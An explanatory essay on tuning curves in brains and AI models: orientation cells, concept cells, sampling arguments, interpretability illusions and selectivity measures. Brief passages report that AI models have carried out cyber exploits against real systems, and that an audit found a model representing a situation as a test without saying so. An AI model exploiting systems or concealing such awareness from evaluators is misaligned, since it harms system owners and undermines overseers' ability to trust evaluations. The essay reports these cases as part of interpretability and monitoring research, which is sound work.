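# Tuning curves in brains and AI systems: telling real structure from products of the analysis

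## Tuning curves and the dispute over what they show

A tuning curve is a graph of how strongly a neuron responds, on average, as some property of the world changes, such as the pitch of a tone, the tilt of a line, or a rat's position in a box. Neuroscientists have relied on these graphs for more than half a century, and researchers who study artificial neural networks now draw them for the units inside image and language models. The appeal is much the same in both fields, because people can't interpret a neuron's brief electrical pulses (spikes) or an artificial unit's numerical output until someone relates them to something with a name.

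Researchers disagree about what a clean tuning curve shows. A neuron that fires most for a line tilted at 60 degrees may be part of how the animal sees tilt. It may instead respond to something that happened to vary with tilt in that experiment, or carry a signal that no other part of the brain uses. The peak may even come from how the experimenter selected cells and processed the data.

### Making a tuning curve

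The standard first example comes from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. The cells did not respond to the small round spots of light they tried first. *The life of the cortical column* recounts that one day in 1958, they slid a black dot into their ophthalmoscope and a cell they had been following for hours began to fire. The edge of the glass slide had cast a faint moving line, and the cell was responding to that line at one particular tilt rather than to the dot.

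Hubel and Wiesel published a first account of their recordings in *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex* (1959). In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (1962), they described 303 cells and classed 233 of them as "simple". A simple cell responds to light in a small patch of the visual field, its receptive field, which is divided into parallel strips. Light on one strip raises the cell's firing, and light on the next lowers it. For many of these cells, the best stationary stimulus was a narrow slit of light lying exactly along the central strip. Turning the slit by more than about 5 to 10 degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it.

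To turn an observation like that into a curve, an experimenter chooses a variable, presents some of its values several times each, and averages the spike counts for each value. The invented counts below are for a cell tested with a slit at six orientations, five times each.

| Orientation of slit | Spikes on each of five trials | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2, 0, 1, 3, 1 | 1.4 |
| 30° | 4, 2, 6, 3, 5 | 4.0 |
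| 60° | 11, 7, 14, 9, 12 | 10.6 |
| 90° | 6, 9, 4, 8, 5 | 6.4 |
| 120° | 1, 3, 2, 0, 2 | 1.6 |
| 150° | 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 | 0.8 |

The tuning curve is the plot of the last column against the first. Its height at stimulus value s is f(s) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)/n, where the r's are the responses on the n trials that used s. This average estimates the response to expect given s. It includes the effects of anything else that changed from trial to trial, such as how deeply the cat was asleep, but the curve doesn't show them separately.

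The tallest point is at 60 degrees, but the peak is only one way to define the cell's preferred orientation. Another common method treats each mean response as an arrow whose length is the mean and whose direction is twice the orientation. The orientation is doubled because a line rotated by 180 degrees is the same line. Adding the six arrows and halving the direction of the sum gives a preferred orientation of about 65 degrees. The length of the sum divided by the total length of the arrows measures selectivity, which is 0.55 here. This measure ranges from 0, when the cell responds equally to every orientation, to 1, when it fires at only one of the six.

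Many experimenters also fit a smooth function through the points, usually a bell-shaped Gaussian, so they can read off a peak and a width between the values they tested. *Model-Free Estimation of Tuning Curves and Their Attentional Modulation* (Helmer, Kozyrev and colleagues, 2016) examines how much the choice of function matters, using recordings from four monkeys in area MT, a part of the visual cortex that responds to motion. The stimuli moved in 12 directions, 30 degrees apart, which is about as fine as such experiments usually get. The real cells were much noisier than the invented one, with a standard deviation across repeats that was typically 38 per cent of the mean in one version of the task and 72 per cent in the other. The team fitted eight functions to the cells, and nearly every function gave an acceptable fit to nearly every cell.

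They then simulated cells with known tuning curves and the same amount of noise, and most of the eight functions fitted those too, so goodness of fit could not identify the true shape. The Gaussian scored best for only 6 to 15 per cent of the real cells on a measure that penalises extra parameters, and the choice of function changed some of the conclusions about how attention affects tuning. Where a good fit existed, though, features that the team read directly from the averages agreed with the fitted ones. The rough location of a clean peak therefore seems fairly reliable, but its exact position and width depend partly on the function used.

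Some variables, such as the location of a freely moving animal, are not presented in separate trials. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported place cells, which fire mainly when a rat is in a particular location. They found them in the hippocampus, a curled structure deep in the brain that matters for memory and navigation. In 2005 a group led by May-Britt and Edvard Moser described grid cells in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, each of which fires at many locations that form a triangular lattice. The tuning curve of a place cell or grid cell is a map of its firing rate across the floor. The experimenter divides the floor into small squares (bins) and, for each one, divides the number of spikes by the number of seconds the rat spent there, so 12 spikes in 3 seconds become 4 per second. A corner that the rat crossed once, in half a second, can look inactive or very active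 by chance. Laboratories use different conventions for how sharp a map must be before its cell counts as a place cell.

### Four claims from one curve

A curve like the one in the table can turn up in support of four quite different claims.

The most modest is covariation: the response changes with the variable. A curve comes closest to establishing this on its own. The six means should differ by more than they would if someone had dealt the 30 spike counts out to the orientations at random. (Shuffling is a fair comparison when the trials are independent, and often they are not.)

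Specificity is the stronger claim that a unit responds to this variable and not to others. A tuning curve for one variable cannot show this, because the experiment held the others constant. The cells that Hubel and Wiesel recorded were sensitive to much more than orientation. A simple cell needed the slit in the right position as well as at the right angle. In one pair of neighbouring cells, one responded only to slow movement and the other only to fast. Another 70 cells were "complex", and one of these did not respond to round spots of any size but responded to a horizontal slit almost anywhere in a patch of the visual field 3 degrees wide. That cell and a simple cell could have nearly identical orientation curves, and calling both "orientation cells" would be accurate but would leave out that the simple cell is just as much a position cell.

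A further claim is that other parts of the system use the signal. A recording from one cell can't show this directly. Testing it requires silencing or stimulating the cell, or at least tracking what happens downstream.

The broadest claim is organisation, meaning that the system is built around the variable. Hubel and Wiesel investigated this separately. They pushed an electrode through the cortex, noted the preferred orientation of each cell it met, burned tiny marks along the way, and later sliced the brain to work out where each cell had been. They found that cells in the same column of tissue, from the surface down to the white matter, shared a preferred orientation, which individual tuning curves could not have shown without the anatomy.

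These four claims don't form a scale from weaker to stronger. A brain could read tilt from a population of cells even if none of them is specific to tilt, and a cell could be highly specific yet have no effect on anything. Much of the confusion arises because the verb "represents" can mean any of the four. Many disputes over tuning curves are about which claim the data justify. In a typical case, there is decent evidence of covariation, but the stated conclusion is about use or organisation.

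### What averaging over trials hides

Averaging makes it harder than it looks to get from showing that a neuron's firing covaries with a stimulus to showing that the brain uses that covariation. Experimenters have good reason to average, since a neuron may fire only a few spikes in response to a stimulus, and its response varies from trial to trial. But downstream neurons receive one trial at a time, as Mark Humphries stresses in *Averaging is a convenient fiction of neuroscience*, published in The Transmitter. A mean of 5 spikes could come from a cell that fires 5 on every trial, or from one that fires 20 on every fourth trial and none on the rest. Both cells would have the same tuning curve, but a downstream cell that had to act on a single trial would receive very different input from each.

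Humphries's main example is a theory of decisions. Monkeys watched a cloud of moving dots and reported whether most of them were going left or right. Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, part of the cortex, appeared to ramp up their firing as evidence for one answer built up, until the firing reached a threshold and the monkey chose. The ramps were averages over trials and over neurons. Suppose a neuron jumps from 10 to 50 spikes per second at a single moment, which is equally likely to fall anywhere in a one-second trial. The average over many trials then climbs in a straight line from 10 to 50, even though no individual trial has a ramp.

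When researchers looked at neurons one by one, most did not ramp while the dots were moving, and some lowered their firing for what seemed to be their preferred direction. On single trials, the firing of some cells looks more like a step and that of others more like a ramp. Each trial has so few spikes that the two are hard to tell apart, and researchers still disagree. These findings don't refute the theory, because the summed activity of many neurons at each moment may look like the average over trials, in which case the rest of the brain could read a ramp from it. Humphries complains that nobody knows whether it does, although recordings from hundreds of neurons at once now make it possible to check.

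### The same graph inside AI models

Mechanistic interpretability researchers examine the internals of a trained neural network to explain how it computes its outputs. Each artificial neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to produce a single number, its activation. A language model repeats this through many layers for every token (a word or piece of a word), so each token has a list of thousands of activations at each layer.

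The Transmitter's *Trading places* lists single-neuron tuning among the tools that neuroscientists have brought to the study of AI systems, and says that machine-learning researchers who don't borrow from neuroscience often reinvent similar tools. In image models, the method can be applied directly, and researchers have plotted the activation of "curve detector" units against the angle of a curved line. Text has no such axis, so researchers usually list the passages that activate a neuron most, which show only the peak of a tuning curve and leave out the rest. A person or another model then writes a short description based on the list.

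Early on, many neurons seemed to have several unrelated peaks. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. This led researchers to shift their focus from neurons towards features. A feature is a property of the input that a model is said to represent, often as a direction in its activations, meaning a particular weighted mix of neurons.

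A probe tests for a feature the researcher has already named. For example, a researcher can collect a model's activations for French and English sentences and train a simple classifier to tell them apart. The classifier's weights then give a direction for "French". If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain information about the language, but the model may not use it, just as a response can covary with a feature without being used to represent it.

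A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained without labels, that approximates an activation vector a as a sum z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …. The d's are learned directions, and the z's, called latents, are nearly all zero for any one input. In a common version, training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty on the total size of the latents. Each latent gets its own list of top passages and its own description, so it has a tuning curve too. From here on, "unit" means a biological neuron, an artificial neuron or an SAE latent.

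Researchers have also applied methods from AI interpretability to brains. Ba, Matias and Tolooshams (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a kind of sparse autoencoder that analyzes brain recordings from single trials instead of averages. Their team used it to separate the responses of dopamine neurons into a part that follows the value of a stimulus and a part that follows how much it stands out.

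In autumn 2026 several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too soon. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) in one language model, Qwen3-32B, have one main job. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had counted only about 1.7 per cent of neurons as interpretable, by its most generous measure. The models, tools and criteria all changed between the two estimates, so it is hard to say how much of the rise is due to differences in the networks themselves. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on how weak activations are treated and on what counts as one thing. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, make the same point about what counts as a single concept, and prefer to ask what a neuron does inside the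 network.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports a neuron in a Llama model that shows the difference. An automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention the name John, but the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John" in two unrelated settings: when the prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Even a good tuning curve would miss this effect, because it describes only what activates the neuron.

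The laboratories' goals for this work have also changed. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand the mechanisms inside models fully. By December 2026 it had moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write reveals less. Another is that models have actually misbehaved, including through cyber exploits against real systems, and the investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

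Some newer tools skip the list of top passages. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions pointed to cases where the model represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. Because the training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward true explanations, the team checked its cases with independent methods. Lindsey's team does not yet consider tools that turn activity into text reliable enough to be a main line of defence, but Anthropic already runs production monitors built on them, so a mistaken claim about what a unit represents can now end up in an incident report.

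Interpretability researchers have two advantages over Hubel and Wiesel. They can record every activation in a network on as many inputs as they like, whereas the 1962 paper covered 303 of the many millions of cells in a cat's visual cortex. They also don't need to average out noise across trials, because the same text run through the same weights gives the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences, and they can change one word or one unit while holding everything else fixed.

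The analysis still involves averaging. A unit's mean activation on "French sentences" pools thousands of sentences, and a moderate mean may hide a strong response to a few of them, perhaps the ones about food. Complete access also doesn't make a complete explanation feasible. *Trading places* cites results showing that, in the worst case, the number of interventions needed to understand a circuit fully grows exponentially with the number of neurons. For 300 units, roughly as many as Hubel and Wiesel recorded, there are about 10⁹⁰ subsets to silence.

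## Choosing test stimuli: grandmother cells and the limits of sampling

Six orientations, 30 degrees apart, sample the full range of line tilts, and a cell with a smooth tuning curve is unlikely to have a second peak between them. People, places and topics of conversation have no comparable axis to sample along. An adult can recognise tens of thousands of things, but an experimenter with half an hour at a patient's bedside can show only about a hundred pictures. The claim that a cell responds to one person and nobody else therefore depends mostly on how the cell would respond to pictures the experimenter didn't show.

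Neuroscientists have argued about this for half a century, usually under the name "grandmother cell". They have found a fairly good method for estimating how a cell would respond to pictures it wasn't tested with.

### One cell per concept, or many

*Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) traces the term to a story that the neuroscientist Jerry Lettvin told students at MIT around 1969. A fictional surgeon, Akakhi Akakhievitch, finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, whether she is alive, stuffed, upside down or in a caricature. He destroys all of them in the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of a Philip Roth novel. Portnoy still remembers the blintzes he ate on Thursdays, but not who cooked them. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells.

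The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had already proposed much the same thing in earnest. In 1967 he predicted "gnostic units", single neurons that respond to a particular face, hand, facial expression or place. He was extending Hubel and Wiesel's finding that cells further along the visual pathway responded to more specific shapes over a wider range of positions. He also drew on cases of patients who could no longer recognise faces after brain damage. Gross's laboratory soon found cells in the monkey's temporal lobe that fired selectively to hands and to faces. However, most of the face cells also responded to many other faces, though more weakly.

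In his 1972 "neuron doctrine," Horace Barlow took a middle position. He thought a single cell could not represent everything in a percept, but a small number of very selective cells could. He called them cardinal cells, in contrast to the single "pontifical" cell that William James had imagined at the top of the brain, because the church has many cardinals under one pope.

Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, compare these positions using a single number, a, the fraction of all the things a person can recognise that make a given cell respond. If a person can recognise U things, a grandmother cell has a = 1/U. In a fully distributed code, a is about 1/2, so each cell responds to about half of those things and only the pattern across many cells identifies a grandmother. In a sparse code, a is small but well above 1/U. Earlier recordings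 from one visual area of the monkey's temporal lobe had given a value for a of about a third.

The codes differ in how many things they can represent. Twenty cells, each either on or off, can represent 20 things if each thing has its own cell, 190 if each has its own pair of cells, and about a million if any pattern of on and off cells can be used. As the capacity grows, an observer learns less from the firing of any one cell.

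The definition limits how many things a cell responds to, but any number of cells can respond to the same thing. Lettvin's surgeon had 18,000 to destroy. One common objection to grandmother cells is the lack of patients who have lost the ability to recognise a single, highly familiar object, and *Grandmother cells* (2016) reports finding no such case. But if thousands of cells respond to a grandmother and are scattered among cells for other things, hardly any injury would destroy all of them and spare the rest, so the lack of such patients is weak evidence against grandmother cells.

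### Cells for Jennifer Aniston and Halle Berry

The recordings that revived the argument came from eight people with severe epilepsy, whose surgeons had implanted electrodes to find out where their seizures began. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) used these electrodes to record neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala. In a screening session, they showed each patient about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects, some of them chosen after an interview with the patient. Later they showed three to eight variants of every picture that had produced a response. Each variant appeared six times, for one second each time.

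They recorded 993 units in the later sessions. Of these, 650 were "multi-units", the combined signals of several neurons that they could not separate. A unit counted as responding to a picture if its firing rose more than 5 standard deviations above its baseline, with at least two spikes. By that rule, 132 units responded to at least one picture, and each responded to 2.8 per cent of the pictures on average.

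One unit in the hippocampus of a patient who saw 87 pictures in a session fired about five spikes to each of the seven photographs showing the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, and was otherwise nearly silent. Another patient had a unit that fired to photographs of Halle Berry, to a drawing of her, to Berry dressed as Catwoman (but not to other people dressed as Catwoman) and to her written name. A face and a string of letters share no visual features, so the unit can't have been responding to her looks alone. Researchers now call units like these concept cells.

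The team measured how well a unit separated one person from the rest by the area under an ROC curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen picture of the person evokes a larger response than a randomly chosen picture of anything else. A unit whose responses don't separate the two groups of pictures scores 0.5, and one that separates them perfectly scores 1. The Aniston unit scored 1.00. Fifty-one units scored higher for one individual, building, animal or object than for any of 99 random groupings of the same pictures, and their median score was 0.94.

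These scores depend on which pictures the patients saw. The roughly 89 pictures in a later session were mostly different views of about 14 people or objects, plus some single pictures of other things, so "no response to anything else" covers fewer alternatives than the number of pictures suggests. Quian Quiroga and colleagues wrote that they did not mean to imply that these cells code for only one thing, and eight of the 51 units already responded to two. They also thought that finding pictures to drive these cells in so short a time suggested that the cells respond to more than one thing, since a cell with a single subject would be very hard to find.

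*How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the Aniston unit also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the sitcom *Friends*.

### Estimating the responses nobody tested

Suppose a cell responds to a fraction a of all things, and an experimenter shows S things picked at random. The probability that the cell responds to none of the S things is (1 − a)^S, and the probability that it responds to exactly one is S × a × (1 − a)^(S−1).

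If a = 0.005 and S = 100, a cell has a 0.61 probability of responding to none of the pictures, so it has a 0.39 probability of responding to at least one. The probability that it responds to exactly one is 0.30. So 77 per cent (0.30/0.39) of the cells that respond at all respond to a single picture and look like grandmother cells. Yet if the patient knows 20,000 things, each of these cells responds to about 100 of them. The table repeats the calculation for other values of a.

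| Things the cell responds to, out of 20,000 | Chance of any response to 100 pictures | Share of responding cells with exactly one response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 10% | 95% |
| 100 | 39% | 77% |
| 400 | 87% | 31% |

Experimenters tend to notice the right-hand column, but its values are nearly the same for a cell with one subject and a cell with twenty. The middle column differs by a factor of about twenty between those two rows. The useful evidence is therefore how many of the recorded cells respond to anything, and a striking example like the Aniston unit adds very little to it.

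Waydo and colleagues used this reasoning to estimate a. They treated every value of a as equally likely at first, then used Bayes's rule to update on the responses. For a single cell that responds to s pictures out of S, the updated probability density is proportional to a^s × (1 − a)^(S−s). One response to 100 pictures gives a curve that peaks at 1 per cent but leaves values up to about 4.6 per cent plausible, which would mean the cell responds to more than 900 things. Because one cell gives such an imprecise estimate, the team used all the cells in each session, silent as well as active, and averaged the curves from 34 sessions with 1,425 units in 11 patients.

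With the criterion of 5 standard deviations, the average value of a was 0.54 per cent. By an older estimate, adults recognise between 10,000 and 30,000 objects, so a typical cell would respond to between 50 and 150 of them. If the region has roughly a billion neurons, 0.54 per cent also implies that about 5 million respond to a typical picture. Despite its title, *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept*, the discoverers' own popular account in Scientific American, says that stumbling on one neuron for Aniston strongly suggests there are others.

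The estimate is not accurate to two decimal places. Lowering the criterion to 3 standard deviations raises it from 0.54 to 1.2 per cent. Leaving out half of the silent units instead, on the assumption that they serve some other function, raises it to 0.9 per cent. Two other biases make the estimate too high. Electrodes miss most of the neurons near them because those neurons hardly ever fire, and the experimenters chose pictures that they expected to draw responses. The model also assumes that all cells share one value of a. It predicted about 16 responsive units in a typical session, but the real average was 8, although the number of pictures that drew a response was close to the prediction. One would expect this pattern if cells differ a lot, with many responding to almost nothing and a minority responding to more pictures than average.

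Waydo and colleagues raise one way that a nearly one-to-one code could still fit the data. In a typical session, 8 of 42 units, or about 19 per cent, responded to at least one of 88 pictures. If each unit had a single subject among 20,000, the figure should have been under half a per cent. But perhaps these cells represent only what has come up recently, instead of everything the patient knows. If there were about 470 such subjects, and the experimenters happened to pick 88 of them, one subject per cell would produce 19 per cent. This seems less far-fetched given that the pictures included relatives and favourite celebrities, and a test with 88 pictures can't rule it out. The cell would be a rather different object, though, because its subject might change from week to week.

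### Can a cell stand for one thing and respond to many?

In 2009 Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, published a long defence in *Psychological Review* of localist coding, in which a single unit stands for a single thing. Zimmer (2009), writing in *Discover*, described the paper as a call to take Lettvin's fictional surgeon seriously.

Bowers's main point was that a cell can respond to things it does not represent. Many psychological models of reading have one unit per word. When such a model is shown the word "dog", the "dog" unit becomes most active, but the "dot" unit also becomes somewhat active because the words share letters. The "dot" unit still represents only the word "dot". Similarly, a neuron could represent one person and still respond weakly to people who resemble her. *An extension of the localist representation theory*, which favours this view, describes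 a hippocampal neuron that fired to pictures of Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name, and less strongly to Whoopi Goldberg. On a localist reading, the neuron represents Winfrey and responds to Goldberg because the two are similar.

David Plaut and James McClelland, who had helped to develop models with distributed codes, replied that Bowers was taking too narrow a view of distributed codes, some of which contain very selective units. They also asked what gives a localist unit its meaning. If a cell can respond to several things and still stand for only one, localists need a rule for deciding which. In another reply, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and Gabriel Kreiman argued that localist, sparse and distributed codes lie on a continuum, and that researchers often can't place a cell in one class from recordings. *The Value of Failure in Science* more bluntly criticises the defence for relying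 too heavily on the mere possibility of such cells.

The sampling argument makes Plaut and McClelland's question harder to answer. The natural rule is that a cell stands for whatever drives it most strongly. But suppose a cell responds to 100 things out of 20,000, and an experimenter's random hundred pictures include one of them. The chance that this one drives the cell most strongly is 1 in 100. The neuron that fired for Oprah Winfrey may have responded more strongly to someone the patient was never shown. Bowers is right that extra responses do not refute a localist code, but a handful of selective responses can't support one either. To test the idea, a localist would have to find out whether the other 99 things resemble the one that drives the cell most strongly, as "dot" resembles "dog".

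### Other faces, stories and questions

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons*, examined what people who activate the same neuron have in common. They showed 12 patients 500 photographs of 50 celebrities, ten of each. Of the 1,577 neurons they analysed, 155 distinguished between the celebrities. Only 53 of these responded to a single person, while the other 102 responded to two or three on average. The team then used a face-recognition network to map the photographs by visual similarity. For 42 of the 102, everyone the neuron responded to fell within one region of the map. These neurons apparently respond to a type of face, such as one with a certain skin tone or eye shape, so they respond to several people who share those features.

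In *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) object that each photograph appeared only once, that the criterion for a response was weak, and that the neurons fired too late (438 milliseconds for the cells that responded to one person) to be analysing a face. They also think that people who look alike may be linked in the patient's memory. Their example is a cell that fired to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who played opponents in the *Rocky* films, but not to Sylvester Stallone, who played Rocky.

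The criticism of the criterion is partly justified. The first test used a 5 per cent significance level, so about 79 of 1,577 neurons should pass by chance. The second required a response to at least one person that was 2 or more standard deviations above the neuron's average across people, which will often happen by chance with 50 people. Chance could therefore account for many of the 155 neurons. But chance can't easily explain the finding by Cao and colleagues that a neuron's region on the map predicted its response to new faces. The memory explanation is harder to dismiss, because looks and associations overlap in their data. Of the 62 neurons they classified by both, 16 followed looks alone, 6 association alone, 21 both and 19 neither.

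An experiment may also test a cell in too few circumstances. A cell that fires for a friend in the laboratory might fire only for that friend on a laptop, or only while the patient is doing a particular task. Rodent hippocampal cells often change what they respond to in new surroundings. Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, taught nine patients short stories about people their neurons already responded to, with two stories per person. In one, the patient runs into Jackie Chan at the Iguazu waterfalls around Christmas. Of 33 neurons that responded to one of the people or places, 32 responded equally in both of its stories. Of these neurons, 22 could also be analysed while the patients retold the stories without seeing the person's picture, and none distinguished between the stories. A decoder that used all the recorded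 neurons could tell which of two people was in a story 84 per cent of the time, but identified the story no better than chance.

In *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) varied the task instead. Their 16 patients compared pairs of pictures to answer a question such as "Bigger?" or "Older?". Of 3,109 neurons, 597 responded differently to different pictures and 200 to different questions. One neuron fired for a biscuit whatever the question, and another fired for any picture after "Older?". Only 50 responded to particular combinations, such as one that fired for a train when the question was about brightness.

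The two studies agree that most concept cells keep responding to the same subject when the context changes, but they differ on how many are completely unaffected by context. Bausch and colleagues found that 73 of their 597 picture neurons, or 12 per cent, were also sensitive to the question being asked. At that rate, Rey and colleagues should have found about 4 context-sensitive cells among their 33, but they found 1. With so few cells, the gap could easily be chance, and it could also reflect the difference between a story and a question as contexts. Both teams chose their pictures in advance because neurons responded to them, so their results reveal little about the thousands of other things that might drive the same cells.

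Whether the code looks sparse depends partly on what the experimenter tests, because a cell has more chances to contribute when the test uses broad categories than when it uses individuals. Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, showed 100 pictures in ten categories and found that the pattern of activity across neurons followed the categories, well enough for a decoder to classify pictures it had not been trained on. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* also tested categories and describes a distributed code in the hippocampus, where the Aniston and Berry units were found. *Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus* found signs of sparse coding there only for items that patients later remembered, and only when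 firing had risen as the items first appeared.

### Top examples in AI models

In March 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI reported what they called multimodal neurons in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. One neuron responded to photographs of spiders, to the word "spider" in an image, and to drawings and photographs of Spider-Man. They compared it to the Halle Berry neuron, which it closely resembles. They could also test the model on far more images than anyone could show a patient. For some neurons, they hand-labelled images at many levels of activation. A neuron for Donald Trump responded most to Trump and less strongly to political associates such as Mike Pence, much like the cell for Aniston and Kudrow.

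Having plenty of stimuli solves the hippocampal problem, but nobody can read 200,000 sentences, so researchers rely on short lists of the examples that activate a neuron most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that these lists can be very misleading. They ran more than 600,000 sentences from four collections through BERT, a language model from Google, and looked at neurons in its final layer.

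For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meaning of song titles. Those from a set of Wikipedia sentences described events with exact dates, such as an air battle in September 1940, and those from novels described people pulling out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies. Anyone who had used only one collection would have described the neuron clearly and confidently, but the description would have depended on the collection. Across the neurons that the team examined, the four collections produced an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

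The most useful control was a set of random directions, each an arbitrary mix of all 768 neurons in the layer. Readers who did not know whether a list held top sentences or randomly drawn ones agreed that there was a pattern in 80 per cent of the top-sentence lists from real neurons, 82 per cent of those from random directions, and 14 per cent of the lists of randomly drawn sentences. An interpretable list is therefore no evidence that a neuron is special, because an arbitrary direction is about as likely to produce one.

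Bolukbasi and colleagues give a mostly geometric explanation. BERT places similar sentences near each other, and each collection of sentences fills its own region of the space of activations. The few sentences furthest along any direction within the Quora region will therefore be neighbours, and so about the same sort of thing, even if the direction itself means nothing. Human readers added to the problem, since some found patterns nearly three times as often as others.

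The team also tried a test that uses every sentence. They sorted the sentences in each collection by how strongly they activated a neuron, divided them into five equal groups, and counted how often a given word appeared in each group. If the neuron tracks the word, the count should rise or fall steadily across the five groups, which happens by chance 2 times in 120, or 1.7 per cent of the time. In any single collection, 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs passed, but only 1.9 per cent passed in all four. Passing all four by chance would be extremely rare, so some of these pairs reflect real, general relationships, though more than nine in ten of the relationships visible in one collection did not hold across all four. The words most often involved were ordinary ones like "can", "is" and "that", which would be hard to guess from a list about song titles.

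The easiest remedy is to draw text from several sources. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the neurons it studies probably avoid the illusion, because each one predicts a particular next word and because the examples that activate each one most strongly came from at least two parts of a varied collection of text. But requiring only two parts is a weak test, and the examples still cover only each neuron's strongest responses.

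More recent work has also examined weaker activations. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), Tuomas Oikarinen and colleagues asked people to judge whether a description fits a neuron's activations across all inputs. Most inputs barely activate a neuron, so a random sample would waste the judges' time. The team instead oversampled informative inputs and weighted the answers to correct for this, which greatly reduced the judging needed without biasing the estimate towards the strongest activations. How to treat weak activations is still unsettled, and Cammarata's count of neurons with one main function depends on the answer.

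### Scores for selectivity

Researchers who want a number instead of a list can choose from several measures, which can give very different values for the same unit. For example, an invented unit is tested on 100,000 sentences, of which 1,000 are about Canada. Its activation is 10 on 95 of the Canada sentences, 2 on another 205, and zero on the remaining 700. Among the 99,000 other sentences, its activation is 10 on 5 sentences, 2 on 3,695, and zero on the rest.

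| Measure | What it asks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, top 100 | What share of the 100 strongest examples are about Canada? | 95% |
| Class selectivity | How far apart are the mean activations for Canada and for everything else, divided by their sum? | 0.90 |
| ROC area | How often does a sentence about Canada get a higher activation than another sentence, counting ties as half? | 0.63 |
| Precision, whole range | What share of all 4,000 sentences that activate the unit are about Canada? | 7.5% |
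| Recall | What share of the sentences about Canada activate the unit? | 30% |

This unit misses most sentences about Canada, and more than nine in ten of its activations have some other cause, yet the two scores at the top would justify calling it a Canada unit. Class selectivity is high because the average for everything else includes a vast number of zeros, so the 3,695 weak responses barely raise it. These two scores may still be the relevant ones if later layers respond only to strong activations, but if later layers also use weak ones, the label is wrong most of the time.

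In 2020, Bowers, Ella Gale and colleagues compared such measures on units in AlexNet, an image-recognition network, and found that precision and class selectivity gave misleadingly high estimates. Even the units with the best scores were poor detectors, because they missed many members of their class, responded to many images outside it, or both. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), Oikarinen and colleagues tested the measures by drastically changing which inputs carry the concept's label, and found that the scores on many common measures hardly changed. Precision among the top examples has a weakness of this kind because it doesn't count instances of the concept that the unit misses.

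The ROC area, the measure used for the concept cells, takes in the whole range of responses but ignores how rare the target is. Suppose a patient knows 20,000 things, and a cell responds equally to Jennifer Aniston and 99 others, and to nothing else. Tested on all 20,000, the cell would have an ROC area of 0.998 for Aniston. If all 20,000 turned up equally often, the chance that the patient was looking at Aniston when the cell fired would be 1 in 100.

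## Setting a criterion: which cells count as place cells

To turn a selectivity score such as the ROC area into a label, researchers pick a cut-off and give every unit above it a name. They have done this many times with place cells without agreeing on a cut-off. Talpir, Sheintuch and colleagues (2025), in *All active hippocampal pyramidal cells are place cells*, note that published estimates of the share of hippocampal neurons that are place cells range from 20 to 90 per cent. Differences between animals and environments explain some of this range, but the criterion can matter just as much. Four published methods applied to the same set of mouse recordings gave estimates between 4 and 47 per cent.

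That comparison comes from Grijseels, Shaw and colleagues (2021), in *Choice of method of place cell classification determines the population of cells*. They quote O'Keefe's definition from 1976, under which the rat's position had to be "a necessary condition for maximal unit firing". The definition doesn't specify how much higher the firing must be in the preferred place, how large that place can be, or on how many visits the cell can fail to respond.

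### Five criteria

All the common criteria start from a map of average activity in each bin. On a narrow track, each bin is a short stretch of track instead of a square of floor. Grijseels and colleagues used calcium imaging, in which a microscope films a protein that glows more brightly when a neuron is active, so their maps show average brightness.

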